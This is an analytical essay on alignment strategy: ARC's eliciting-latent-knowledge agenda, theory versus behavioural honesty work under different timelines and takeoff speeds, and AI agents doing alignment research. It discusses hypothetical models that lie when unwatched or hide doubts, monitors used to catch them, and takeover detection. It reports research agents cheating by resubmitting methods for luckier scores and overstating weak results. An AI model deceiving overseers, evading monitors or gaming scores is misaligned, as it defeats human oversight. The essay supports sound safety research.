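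In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. His co-authors had different views. They were also unsure whether ontology identification was 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. Cotra commented on ARC's announcement that, as she understood it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another AI safety group, was quite sceptical that a worst-case solution was possible. MIRI was instead encouraging a way of building AI that thinks more like humans, which would make the problem easier.

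The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach. It now tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, precisely enough to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. *Competing with sampling*, by an ARC researcher, describes how in 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of beating random sampling.

Sampling means running a model on many inputs and counting what happens. Suppose a model behaves well until it works out that the year is 2032, and then starts lying. Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a similar example in his talk *Low probability estimation*. Testers could run this model a million times in 2026 on ordinary inputs and never see a lie. ARC wants to analyse the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to estimate how often it would lie. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that this kind of analysis can estimate anything at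 least as well as sampling can.

The best results so far are for untrained networks. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into them. When Hilton's team tried to estimate rare behaviour in language models with one to four layers, methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but did worse than more sophisticated forms of sampling.

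Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and explained his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. In the comments, he admitted that ARC couldn't yet fully explain "even the simplest networks". He said that explaining AlgZoo, a set of small trained models, would be a huge milestone. One of them has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of ARC's current work that most resembles ELK, aims to tell whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. In the vault, the video usually shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If it shows one because of a screen, the method should detect that the usual explanation no longer holds. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't begin to say how it would work, and ARC has put it "mostly on the back burner" while it studies why models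 perform well at all.

Christiano suggested another route in the comments under *Returning to ARC*. If ARC could explain a chess program, it could calculate the program's chance of winning a game, and that chance would fall when the program wasn't trying to win. Similarly, people could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that chance would jump if an AI began to take over.

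This wouldn't work if the AI took over so carefully that an investigation would find nothing, which is the same problem as Fiona's hidden screen. Christiano suggested asking instead what a big investigation would find at the most damning moment, with all the AI systems shut down. He thought answering questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but that it was "still far from bulletproof" and would leave some philosophical work to do. So ARC has moved on to a more concrete problem and left the hardest part of the original one for later.

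One reader outside ARC who later reviewed the ELK report wrote that, as far as they knew, the problem was still open. In 2026 Anthropic listed the problem among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

Researchers have made more progress on finding out whether simple methods work in practice. In Anthropic's 2025 study of dishonest models, which used much the same strategy as Fiona's developers, honesty learned on easy cases partly carried over to other subjects. ARC's breaker had shown only that the strategy could fail, and these experiments suggest that it does fail some of the time, at least on today's models.

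### Slow or stuck?

Nearly five years have passed without a worst-case solution. The problem may just need more time, in which case twenty more years would help a great deal, but they would add little if it has no solution.

The failure to solve ELK by the end of 2022 tells us almost nothing, since Christiano put only a 25% chance on major progress by then. The years since then tell us more, but how much depends on how likely researchers were to have found a solution by now if one exists. If we call this chance $q$ and start from Christiano's 50%, the chance that a solution exists is now

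$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{0.5\,(1-q)+0.5}$$

If $q$ was 30%, the chance has fallen from 50% to about 41%. If $q$ was 80%, it has fallen to about 17%. A low $q$ seems more reasonable, because ARC is small and has spent much of this time explaining networks instead of training reporters. But its change of direction is some evidence that the original approach had stopped producing results.

David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 who left very sceptical of its plans, gives a stronger reason to think the newer work could also get stuck. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that no explanation of a network can account for everything. A language model has simply learned that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and there may be nothing more to explain. But it is then unclear which facts can be left unexplained. If an explanation can take it as a brute fact that a chess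 program values a queen at nine pawns, it could also take it as a brute fact that a model tells the truth. It would then miss a model that tells the truth only when it expects someone to check.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now tries to explain everything that happens inside a network, including the value of a queen, and takes only facts about the outside world as given. He thinks this change makes ARC's claims bolder and easier to prove wrong. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. Under the new position, ARC doesn't have to decide where to stop explaining, but its task is much bigger, and it can't yet explain everything in a network with 432 parameters.

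An outside critic, commenting on Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, doubted that ARC had good evidence for basing its whole plan on one kind of explanation. Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read of the research and said his reply didn't fully answer it.

People inside ARC are more encouraged. The researcher who announced the new goal in 2025 said ARC was making theoretical progress at its fastest pace since 2022, and Winer thinks it has sped up further. They are well placed to judge, but they are measuring progress towards goals ARC has adopted since 2021. An efficient estimator for random networks might be an early step towards an honest reporter, or it might not help at all.

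Winer's account also complicates the claim that theory has to happen in order. He calls ARC's work on estimators "extremely parallelizable", because ARC can give different kinds of network to different academics. But he says that dealing with real-world data currently takes too much background knowledge to hand out this way, and that it will be years before ARC can test its methods for choosing what to align an AI to. More researchers could therefore shorten the current stage a lot, but the later stages would still have to wait for it.

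Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. If ARC explained the AlgZoo models and the method also worked on larger networks, that would suggest the theory was only slow to develop. If the approach failed, ELK could still have a solution, but the most prominent group working on it would have to start again from a different idea.

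### Is theory worth doing on short timelines?

Christiano went back to theory even though he expects AI to improve very quickly. He gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He also thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will stop working before then. If that happened, people would need a new approach, and slowing AI down would probably give them months or years, not decades, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance.

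Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that exceptional for a project of its size. The estimate depends heavily on the 10% figure for ARC's chance of success, and he is judging an approach that he largely designed. Someone who put that chance at 1% would expect a much smaller benefit, and could reasonably prefer to test honesty training on current models.

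Longer timelines would probably raise the 10%, because ARC would have more years to work. They wouldn't necessarily change the 20–30%, which is about whether existing methods can be made to work on much stronger AI. So people who agree on timelines can still value theory very differently if they disagree about how likely the simpler methods are to fail.

Although Christiano chose to work on theory, he thinks the large majority of alignment work should be on scientific understanding, with only a little on the most promising fundamentally new methods.

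### What failed attempts are good for

Christiano and colleagues at ARC argued in 2021 that research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would be useful even if a worst-case solution turned out to be impossible, because the failures show what to measure. One such failure is the human simulator, a reporter that says what a person would believe instead of what the model knows. To detect it, developers need to test the reporter on scenes where people would be fooled but the testers know the truth, because a human simulator and an honest reporter give the same answers when people can see what happened.

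Failed proposals also give developers methods to try. In the comments on ARC's announcement, Christiano suggested training many reporters in different ways and investigating whenever any reports tampering. In an invented example, if five reporters each have a 50% chance of missing a hidden theft and fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. But if training always produces human simulators, all five will miss it every time. Christiano also warned that the idea works only if developers don't reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

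He described ARC's work as an input to a much messier process of experiments, since it would mostly suggest possible methods and difficulties. The work could also give AI systems a clearer problem to work on if they later take over this research.

If ARC is right about this, foundational work becomes useful well before anyone solves ELK, which weakens the argument that it needs long timelines. In the invented example, the foundational project would then remove more than 0.1 units of risk in the 2027 scenario, so preferring the behavioural project would require more confidence in short timelines.

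The early benefits depend on people turning the theory into experiments, which can be difficult. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor reports that ELK made sense philosophically but that it was hard to think of concrete experiments to run on current models. The study of dishonest models shows that such experiments are possible. Its ban on task-specific supervision is close to the restriction that Fiona's developers face. The researchers could still score the results because they worked with lies they already understood or had arranged themselves. Nobody can yet run the same test on a model that knows something no human does.

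## How does the speed of takeoff change the value of each kind of work?

Jacob Hilton's plan to build truthful language models is hard to square with the idea that a slow takeoff favours theory. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he listed five conditions under which the plan would have an advantage over other alignment research:

1. Transformative AI is about 10 to 40 years away.
2. Developers build it with techniques that resemble modern deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.
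3. Takeoff is slow.
4. Alignment may need some new theoretical insight, but not vastly more.
5. Our current picture of the risks is incomplete.

Hilton called the picture incomplete because, in his view, much of the danger comes from things other than AI systems seeking power, such as AI persuasion, social upheaval or authoritarian governments. He thought truthful models would be more useful against those dangers. He also wrote that the more likely simple methods are to work, the less theoretical progress is worth compared with practical progress. He was very unsure how hard alignment would be, so he was drawn to both kinds of work.

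Hilton wrote in January 2022, so his first condition covers roughly 2032 to 2062. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI falls inside that range, but forecasts that AI will automate its own research in 2027 and transform the world soon afterwards fall well outside it. Hilton didn't explain the lower limit, but it fits his idea of a warm-up, because practising on today's models is worth less if transformative AI arrives before the practice is finished. So very short timelines may reduce the value of behavioural work too.

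### What a slow takeoff gives to behavioural work

When a reader asked in the comments what he meant by a slow takeoff, Hilton said he had in mind Christiano's definition, under which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought "continuous takeoff", in which capabilities grow without a sudden jump but could still grow quickly, was more relevant to his plan.

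His plan relies on alignment keeping pace with capabilities and on developers catching dangerous behaviour early, such as deliberate deception to win approval. He had seen no clear signs of such behaviour in the models of 2022. He thought that in a fast takeoff, developers would be less likely to spot such behaviour in time, and methods for making models truthful would be less likely to "scale gracefully" to AGI. He said he might be wrong, because he didn't think he understood the fast-takeoff view well.

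Suppose Emma's company trains a new AI researcher every six months, and each one admits to crashed runs but hides some of its doubts. If AI takes four years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, the company trains about eight of these systems. An investigator might notice the hidden doubts in the third, and the company could change its training before the fourth. If the takeoff lasts four months, it may be over before the investigator has finished studying the first system.

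Forethought also argues that faster progress would leave monitors further behind the models they watch. This matters because the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use trusted, weaker models to constrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring them and producing their training signals. The honesty methods that Emma's company would use work partly like this, since one model grades another's confessions or reads its reasoning for lies. If progress were ten times faster than today, a monitor six months older than the model it watches would be behind by what is now five years of progress, instead of six months.

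Another reader thought honesty training might work well on questions similar to those in its training data and badly on less similar ones. Researchers would then get honest answers to 98% of people's questions and feel that they had solved 98% of the alignment problem. The reader added that a model that can withstand malicious teenagers is only slightly better prepared for a world with much more advanced technology. Hilton agreed that the value of his plan could depend on avoiding such mistakes. A fast takeoff would make these mistakes more harmful, because models would face unfamiliar questions sooner and people would have less time to find out how the models answer them.

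### Two cases that break the pattern

The reader who had asked about slow takeoff thought fast takeoff was more likely than not, and at first didn't see why it would make Hilton's plan much less useful. After Hilton explained why, the reader accepted the general point but could still imagine exceptions in both directions.

One exception is a slow takeoff in which the methods fail anyway. Parents can get small children to be honest, or to believe in Santa Claus, with techniques that stop working when the children grow up. Honesty training might similarly work on AI systems that can't tell which lies their trainers would catch, and fail on smarter ones that can. A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice the failure, but extra time helps most with failures that leave evidence, and the smarter systems would be best at hiding theirs. If Emma's eighth AI researcher lies only when nobody could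 find out, having four years to look may not help her much.

In the other exception, takeoff is fast but the methods keep working past human level. The leading AI project knows it is a few months ahead and spends those months improving its models in steps. At each step, people use one or many copies of the current model to help supervise the training of a slightly stronger one. The reader called this a "throttled takeoff". It works only if the early models are truthful and each model is good enough at overseeing the next.

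A small improvement in honesty methods could matter a great deal here. For example, if the project goes through ten steps, each with a 95% chance of producing an honest successor to the model before it, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. If better methods raise the chance at each step to 99%, the chance that all ten succeed rises to about 90%. The project would need those methods before it started, since a few months is hardly long enough to invent them.

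So the value of behavioural work in a fast takeoff depends on whether the leading project has a lead and is willing to use it up on careful steps. If the project is racing, it won't take those steps, and Hilton's original reasoning applies.

### Why a worst-case solution suits a fast takeoff

Christiano and his colleagues at ARC thought a fast takeoff was a reason to do theory. They wrote that a worst-case solution to ELK would give people a much better chance of surviving if AI improved quickly or the world failed to coordinate its response. They called this ARC's "plan A".

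The reasoning is that a method that works in the worst case doesn't need testing and repair on every new generation of models. ARC wants a solution that needs little extra computation, so a company that refuses to slow down could use it without falling behind its competitors.

Their example of life without a solution is a complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania. People understand so little of it that they can't tell whether it makes drones designed to kill everyone. They could add inspections and better sensors, just as the vault's owner could add cameras, but they would then be in a permanent arms race against their own AI. They might keep up for a while in a slow takeoff, but they would probably lose quickly in a fast one.

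A fast takeoff would also shorten the period that worried ARC, between the first good experiments on ELK and the urgent need for a solution. Suppose that period would last two years at today's pace of progress. At ten times that pace, it would last about ten weeks. A team that started from nothing would have little chance of finding a solution in that time. A team that had spent years listing possible training methods, and the ways each might fail, could at least try the next one when an experiment showed that the current method was breaking down.

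### How valuable, and how likely to be ready

ARC's claim and Hilton's are compatible because ARC was describing what a finished solution would be worth, while Hilton was describing work that improves by trial and error. To compare projects, we need to estimate both the value of success and the chance of succeeding in time.

Suppose roughly human-level AI researchers arrive at the end of 2032. The nine-year theory programme that starts now would finish near the end of 2035. If takeoff lasts four years, the result would arrive about a year before AI is far beyond human level, but if takeoff lasts four months, it would arrive more than two years after that point.

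Nobody can plan theory that precisely, so it is more realistic to think in probabilities. Suppose a worst-case solution would cut the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points in a fast takeoff, but by only 3 in a slow one, where developers would have other ways to catch dishonest systems. Suppose also that the chance of having it in time is 5% if takeoff is fast and 25% if it is slow. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.5 points in a fast takeoff (0.05 × 10) and 0.75 in a slow one (0.25 × 3). The project to find the solution is therefore worth less in a fast takeoff, even though the solution itself would be worth over three times as much, because it is much less likely to be ready in time.

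If the project had a 10% chance of being ready in a fast takeoff, it would be worth a full point there and the order would reverse. The project is worth more in a fast takeoff only if speed raises the value of a solution by a larger factor than it cuts the chance of having one. People who cite ARC's argument for theory but leave out the lower chance of having a solution are making an incomplete argument.

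Behavioural methods face the same trade-off, because reliable honesty training would also be worth more when people have less time to fix mistakes. Aaron Scher argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that once AI research runs with no humans in the loop, it may make no sense to aim to do alignment research then, since "either the crucial alignment work was already done, or we lose". That is too strong if people can still stop the research or if the leading project slows it down. But in a fast takeoff that nobody controls, any kind of honesty work has to be useful when takeoff starts.

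Behavioural methods can be useful by this deadline even if they only partly work, because a method that makes a model honest 65% of the time is better than one that does so 27% of the time. An unfinished theory of belief might suggest some experiments, but it wouldn't give Emma an honest AI. This difference matters more the sooner takeoff starts.

### Do long timelines come with slow takeoffs?

Someone who expects AI to arrive late should probably also expect a slower takeoff. Forethought gives two reasons.

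AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and helping to produce more chips. Better software can be in use within weeks or months, while a new chip factory takes years to build. AI is also likely to take over the faster feedback loops first. If software alone were enough to drive a takeoff, it would probably do so fairly soon. If AI research still isn't fully automated in 2045, the slower loops will probably play a larger part when it is.

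The other reason is that improving AI may be hard. If each improvement takes more effort, money or time than people now think, AI will take longer to reach human level and to move past it.

Both reasons allow exceptions. Takeoff could be very fast even if timelines are long. For instance, companies might spend 15 years building data centres that they can't fully use, and then somebody might discover a much better way to train models. A slow takeoff could also follow a short wait, for instance if AI automates research in 2028 and then runs out of computing power for experiments.

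The table combines the arguments so far. Short timelines here mean that roughly human-level AI researchers arrive within two or three years, and long timelines mean that they take more than ten.

| | Fast takeoff (months or less) | Slow takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Behavioural methods gain most, provided that they work on the first AI researchers without much adjustment. A worst-case solution would be extremely valuable but is very unlikely to be ready. | Behavioural methods gain most. The first AI researchers probably resemble today's models, and developers have years to find and fix failures. Theorists can use those years too. |
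| Long timelines | Foundational work gains most. Researchers have had time to finish it, and developers can't repair weaker methods once takeoff begins. Today's behavioural methods may be out of date. | Both gain. Theorists have the most time, but the need is less urgent because developers can correct behavioural methods as they go. |

Hilton's conditions place his own programme in the bottom right, with long timelines and a slow takeoff, where the usual argument would put theory. He could reasonably prefer practical work there, because decades of gradual progress would give him time to practise and learn from mistakes. A theorist could reply that, with that much time, nobody needs to settle for an imperfect method.

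Foundational work has its clearest advantage when timelines are long and takeoff is fast (bottom left), but Forethought's reasons make that combination less likely. Suppose someone thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, and fast and slow takeoff are equally likely. If timelines and takeoff speed were unrelated, each box would have a 25% chance. If takeoff is slow in 70% of the worlds with long timelines and in 30% of the worlds with short ones, the chance of long timelines with fast takeoff falls to 15%, and the chance of long timelines with slow takeoff rises to 35%. The case for theory on long timelines then rests mostly on worlds with slow takeoff, where people have plenty of time to finish it but could perhaps manage without it.

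In the short-timeline row, takeoff speed changes the value of each kind of work more than it changes how the kinds rank. A funder who is sure that AI research will be automated next year should mostly back behavioural methods, whatever they think about takeoff. Takeoff speed matters more to the choice for a funder with longer timelines.

### Evidence on speed from 2026

Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out whether AI's help with AI research could drive a takeoff by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more people or computing power. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

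In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The loop feeds itself if

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, roughly the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The term $u$ is how much more productive AI research becomes when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of ability. Finally, $k$ is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 6.5.

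They calculate that $u$ has to be at least 15%. The formula gives this if $r$ is about 1, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that $u$ has been around 9% since coding agents came out. At that level, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and the total levels off at about 2.4%. Above 15%, each round would be larger than the one before.

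This is evidence, though not strong, against a takeoff that is already self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think that $u$ is rising. They also find the sizes of their survey figures hard to interpret: some people say that AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure for staff using Claude Mythos Preview is about 4 times. AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI on their own research, which would help to narrow the estimate. A shortage of good data or of computing power for experiments could also weaken the feedback loop later.

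A more worrying view comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a September paper by 22 researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. Based on what they call preliminary evidence, they think this could compress years of progress into months or less. They also cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That figure measures the share of work that AI does, and the pace of progress could rise by much less.

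*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the paper it covers cites estimates of the return to research between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If such returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pace rose smoothly, those 18 months would contain roughly six years of progress.

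We can put these returns into Cunningham and colleagues' formula if we assume that both papers measure much the same thing. With $u$ at 9%, a return of 1.2 gives 0.70, well short of 1. A return of 1.9 gives 1.11, which would mean that the loop is already strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI progress is not yet feeding itself therefore depends on the return, which nobody has measured well. The estimates could also be too high for AI systems, because they come from past research by people, and AI systems might run into limits that people didn't. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news article on the September paper, reports that the paper itself lists hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an explosion.

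Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A takeoff might happen only in the narrow ones. Emma would then quickly become unable to check her AI's reports on training methods, though she could still check its answers about most other subjects. The problem of extracting beliefs that nobody can verify would appear first in AI research, where companies are most eager to rely on AI.

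### Could people see a fast takeoff coming?

The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI is driving its own improvement, which is a problem for a research team that might plan to do behavioural work for now and switch if takeoff starts to look fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models whether AI is driving its own improvement with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. The number compares how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

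In the simplest version of the model, spending more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing this number. A company could therefore have a very fast year while its feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself. Its number could also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because gains grow slowly at first. If improvements spread between companies, the industry as a whole could pass 1 while every company was still below it. We can't tell whether the industry is above or below 1 from METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as in earlier years.

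The time it takes to develop a new AI model also limits the speed of a takeoff. In Burtsev's model, however much research companies do, gains can't grow faster than a rate set by the reproduction number and the length of the development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain takes at least about 1.7 cycles to double, which is ten months if a cycle takes six months and five if it takes three.

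This suggests that a faster takeoff might leave developers with about as many generations to test as a slower one, but less time with each. That would have little effect on automated honesty tests that finish overnight, but would seriously hinder investigations that need a person to think for a month and any theory that its authors had to rework for each new model. Burtsev offers the model to compare mechanisms, not to forecast dates, and the numbers in this example are invented. Still, it gives behavioural researchers a reason to make their tests quick to rerun. It also gives people who intend to switch to theory later a reason to start some of it now, because the signal they are waiting for may come too late to be useful.

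### Slowing down near human level

Takeoff speed is partly a choice. According to InfoCom, the September paper proposes limits on how fast capabilities may grow, along with safety requirements and monitoring that would let people halt high-stakes experiments. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both signed in a personal capacity, so their support doesn't commit their companies to anything, but it matters that people this senior at two leading companies support such limits.

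A limit like this could slow a fast takeoff without changing when AI first reaches human level. Suppose that at today's pace, it would take two years to get from AI researchers whose reports Emma can partly check to ones whose reports nobody can check. At ten times today's pace, she would have about ten weeks with the ones she can partly check. If a rule capped progress at twice today's pace, she would have a year.

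An extra year would help behavioural research a great deal. Emma's company could use it to investigate a sample of reports, retrain its AI, and test whether the AI had stayed honest. It would help theorists much less if they needed nine years. A programme as long as the one described earlier would gain little without a pause of several years or a cap close to today's pace, unless AI systems sped up the programme too.

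Limits also depend on the companies or their governments cooperating. According to InfoCom, the paper warns that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or country, and that even the prospect of this could lead to international conflict. A project three months ahead might therefore use its lead to get further ahead, instead of using those months for honesty research as a throttled takeoff requires. The paper calls for companies to report figures such as the share of research they have automated and their rate of progress. If Burtsev is right, governments would also need some measure of how strongly each generation of AI improves the next, because a limit that applied only after progress had visibly sped up could come too late to give Emma her year.

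## Could AI systems do the foundational work themselves?

A theory programme that would take people nine years could take far less time if AI systems did most of the work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) uses this possibility to defend research that people have no hope of finishing themselves. Suppose AI systems that can do alignment research arrive in 2028. If people have spent two years on a theory of machine belief by then, they can ask the AI to continue from their notes. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter.

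Nesov had in mind subjects such as decision theory, the study of rational choice, which he contrasted with work that could pay off sooner, such as interpretability. Foundational work on belief is also slow to pay off, and ARC's theory of ELK could likewise give AI systems a clearer problem to work on. Even someone certain that AI will take over AI research within two years could accept Nesov's argument. The argument is another reason to raise the foundational project's figure for 2027 in the invented example.

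Nesov didn't estimate how much a half-finished theory would help. In the comments, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that it would be better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. The made-up figures already include roughly that discount, since the foundational project removes 0.8 units in 2035 and 0.1 in 2027. Charbel-Raphaël also wondered whether theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. The argument could be correct even if that is why they like it, provided that AI systems continue the research and do it well.

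### Preparing work for someone else to finish

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that people who plan to hand over their research should have different priorities from people who plan to finish it. A theorist who expects to finish can work for years without convincing anyone, but one who expects to hand over needs the leaders of an AI company, or the AI systems they defer to, to choose that line of research over others. Jurkovic therefore thought researchers should focus on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also advised them to get into a position to supervise AI agents, and to put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier. He noted that these aims can conflict, because an engineering-heavy project may be especially persuasive.

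John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that company leaders would matter much. He expected at least one company to keep selling something close to its best model, which would let outsiders use AI for whatever they liked. He thought theorists should learn to use AI systems well as researchers. Thane Ruthenis answered that companies might stop selling their best models once they became dangerous, and that if progress sped up, a 90-day lag could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Lucas Teixeira added that the companies own most of the computing power and would use it for their own research.

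Whoever is right about access, a theory of belief that only its authors understand would be hard to hand over to AI systems. They would need to write down the problem, how a solution could fail, and how others could tell whether a new proposal works.

### What would an honesty agenda contain?

Christiano and colleagues wrote their ELK report for human readers, but it contains much of what an AI system would need.

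| Part of the agenda | What ELK has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Train a reporter to answer straightforward questions honestly, using little extra computation | A formal definition of knowledge |
| Test cases | Simple imaginary predictors whose workings are fully specified | Predictors as messy as real networks |
| Known counterexamples | The human simulator and its more sophisticated relatives | A reason to think the list is complete |
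| Way to check a proposal | The game between builder and breaker | A check that doesn't depend on people spotting the flaw |

The main test case is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a web of possible facts with links showing which depend on which. Fiona's model of the vault is a smaller Bayes net. An honest reporter would work out what the predictor's net implies about the diamond and translate that into the terms of her net. Real neural networks won't reason this neatly, but a method that fails in this simpler case can't be a worst-case solution.

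The problem statement also defines which failures count. If someone swaps a chair for an identical one, an AI that says it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it has clearly failed. But ELK doesn't require the AI to decide whether a strawberry it assembled from atoms is really a strawberry. Without that boundary, an AI working on ELK might spend its time on puzzles like the strawberry one, or claim to have solved ELK after handling only easy cases.

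The weakest part of having AI systems do this work is checking their proposals. Christiano and colleagues accept that, without a formal definition, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Human judgment was good enough for proposals that failed unmistakably, but it might not be for one that fails subtly and comes from an AI that understands the subject better than its judges do.

### Research with a score

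AI systems already do some alignment research well when a test can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and failing to admit uncertainty. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading existing research and proposing training methods. They tried each method for about 30 minutes on a small open model and shared their scores, but never saw the test questions.

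The best method for each of the ten faults also improved on the untrained model in a test that the agents hadn't been optimising for. The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

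One part of the study bears on Nesov's argument. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the hope that people can help future AI by pointing it in the right direction. However, the agents in both groups had first read the same human research. In a run on flattery without this reading, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with it. This was a single run, so it is only weak evidence that written human work helps even where specific directions don't. The agents could also learn from their scores which ideas worked, and nobody can give them such scores for a theory of belief.

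The study also changes the case for behavioural work. If agents can cheaply find ways to reduce deception on existing tests, a person who spends 2027 doing the same work adds less than they would have without the agents. The researchers suggest that people choose or build the tests, let the agents search for methods, and then refine the best methods. This is close to Jurkovic's advice, and it would shift human effort in both families of honesty research towards stating problems and designing tests.

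### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tests something closer to foundational work. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents couldn't look up, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both without hesitation.

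The two agents did all the engineering and proposed directions much like the human authors' own, but their judgement was worse. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers caught many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with less than half their budget spent, and neither had a paper that met its own standard.

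The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same faults. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better. But these agents had a precise question and plenty of resources, and still couldn't tell whether they had answered it. An AI with the best possible statement of ELK might make the same mistake, and nobody has solved ELK, so no grader could check its answer against a known solution.

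### Research with a proof checker

In mathematics, AI has moved much faster. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from August 2026, including solutions to two problems on a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quartz (2026) reported that each of the ten problems had been open for at least ten years. An unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model produced the arguments, and the company helped translate them into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

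Lean greatly reduces how much people have to trust the AI. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Once Lean has verified a proof, readers only need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

A checker also lets us trust a proof regardless of how many attempts failed before it. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. That number matters for judging how good the model is, but not for judging whether a given proof is correct.

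The same isn't true of a method for making reporters honest. Suppose an AI tries 150 training methods, none of which works, and each has a 2% chance of passing Fiona's tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 95%. If the AI shows her only the one that passed, she will probably think it has solved the problem. In the study of automated researchers, 39 of 1,601 methods involved cheating. The most common form, with 26 cases, was to submit an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers caught these cases because they had the agents' full records, but an AI could also discard ideas without writing them down.

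A proof checker such as Lean could verify some foundational work. ARC's attempt to beat random sampling on simple networks involves exact mathematical claims, so AI mathematicians might speed it up soon. But nobody has turned the part of ARC's work that most resembles ELK into a well-defined conjecture. Lean can't do that, and it takes the kind of judgement that the agents lacked when they tried to write original papers. For now, people have to formulate the conjecture themselves, and Nesov wanted them to start early.

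### Would AI return people's own mistakes?

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer calls one objection to having AI do alignment research "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they don't know how to solve the problem, so if they train it to produce work they approve of, it may learn to repeat their errors persuasively.

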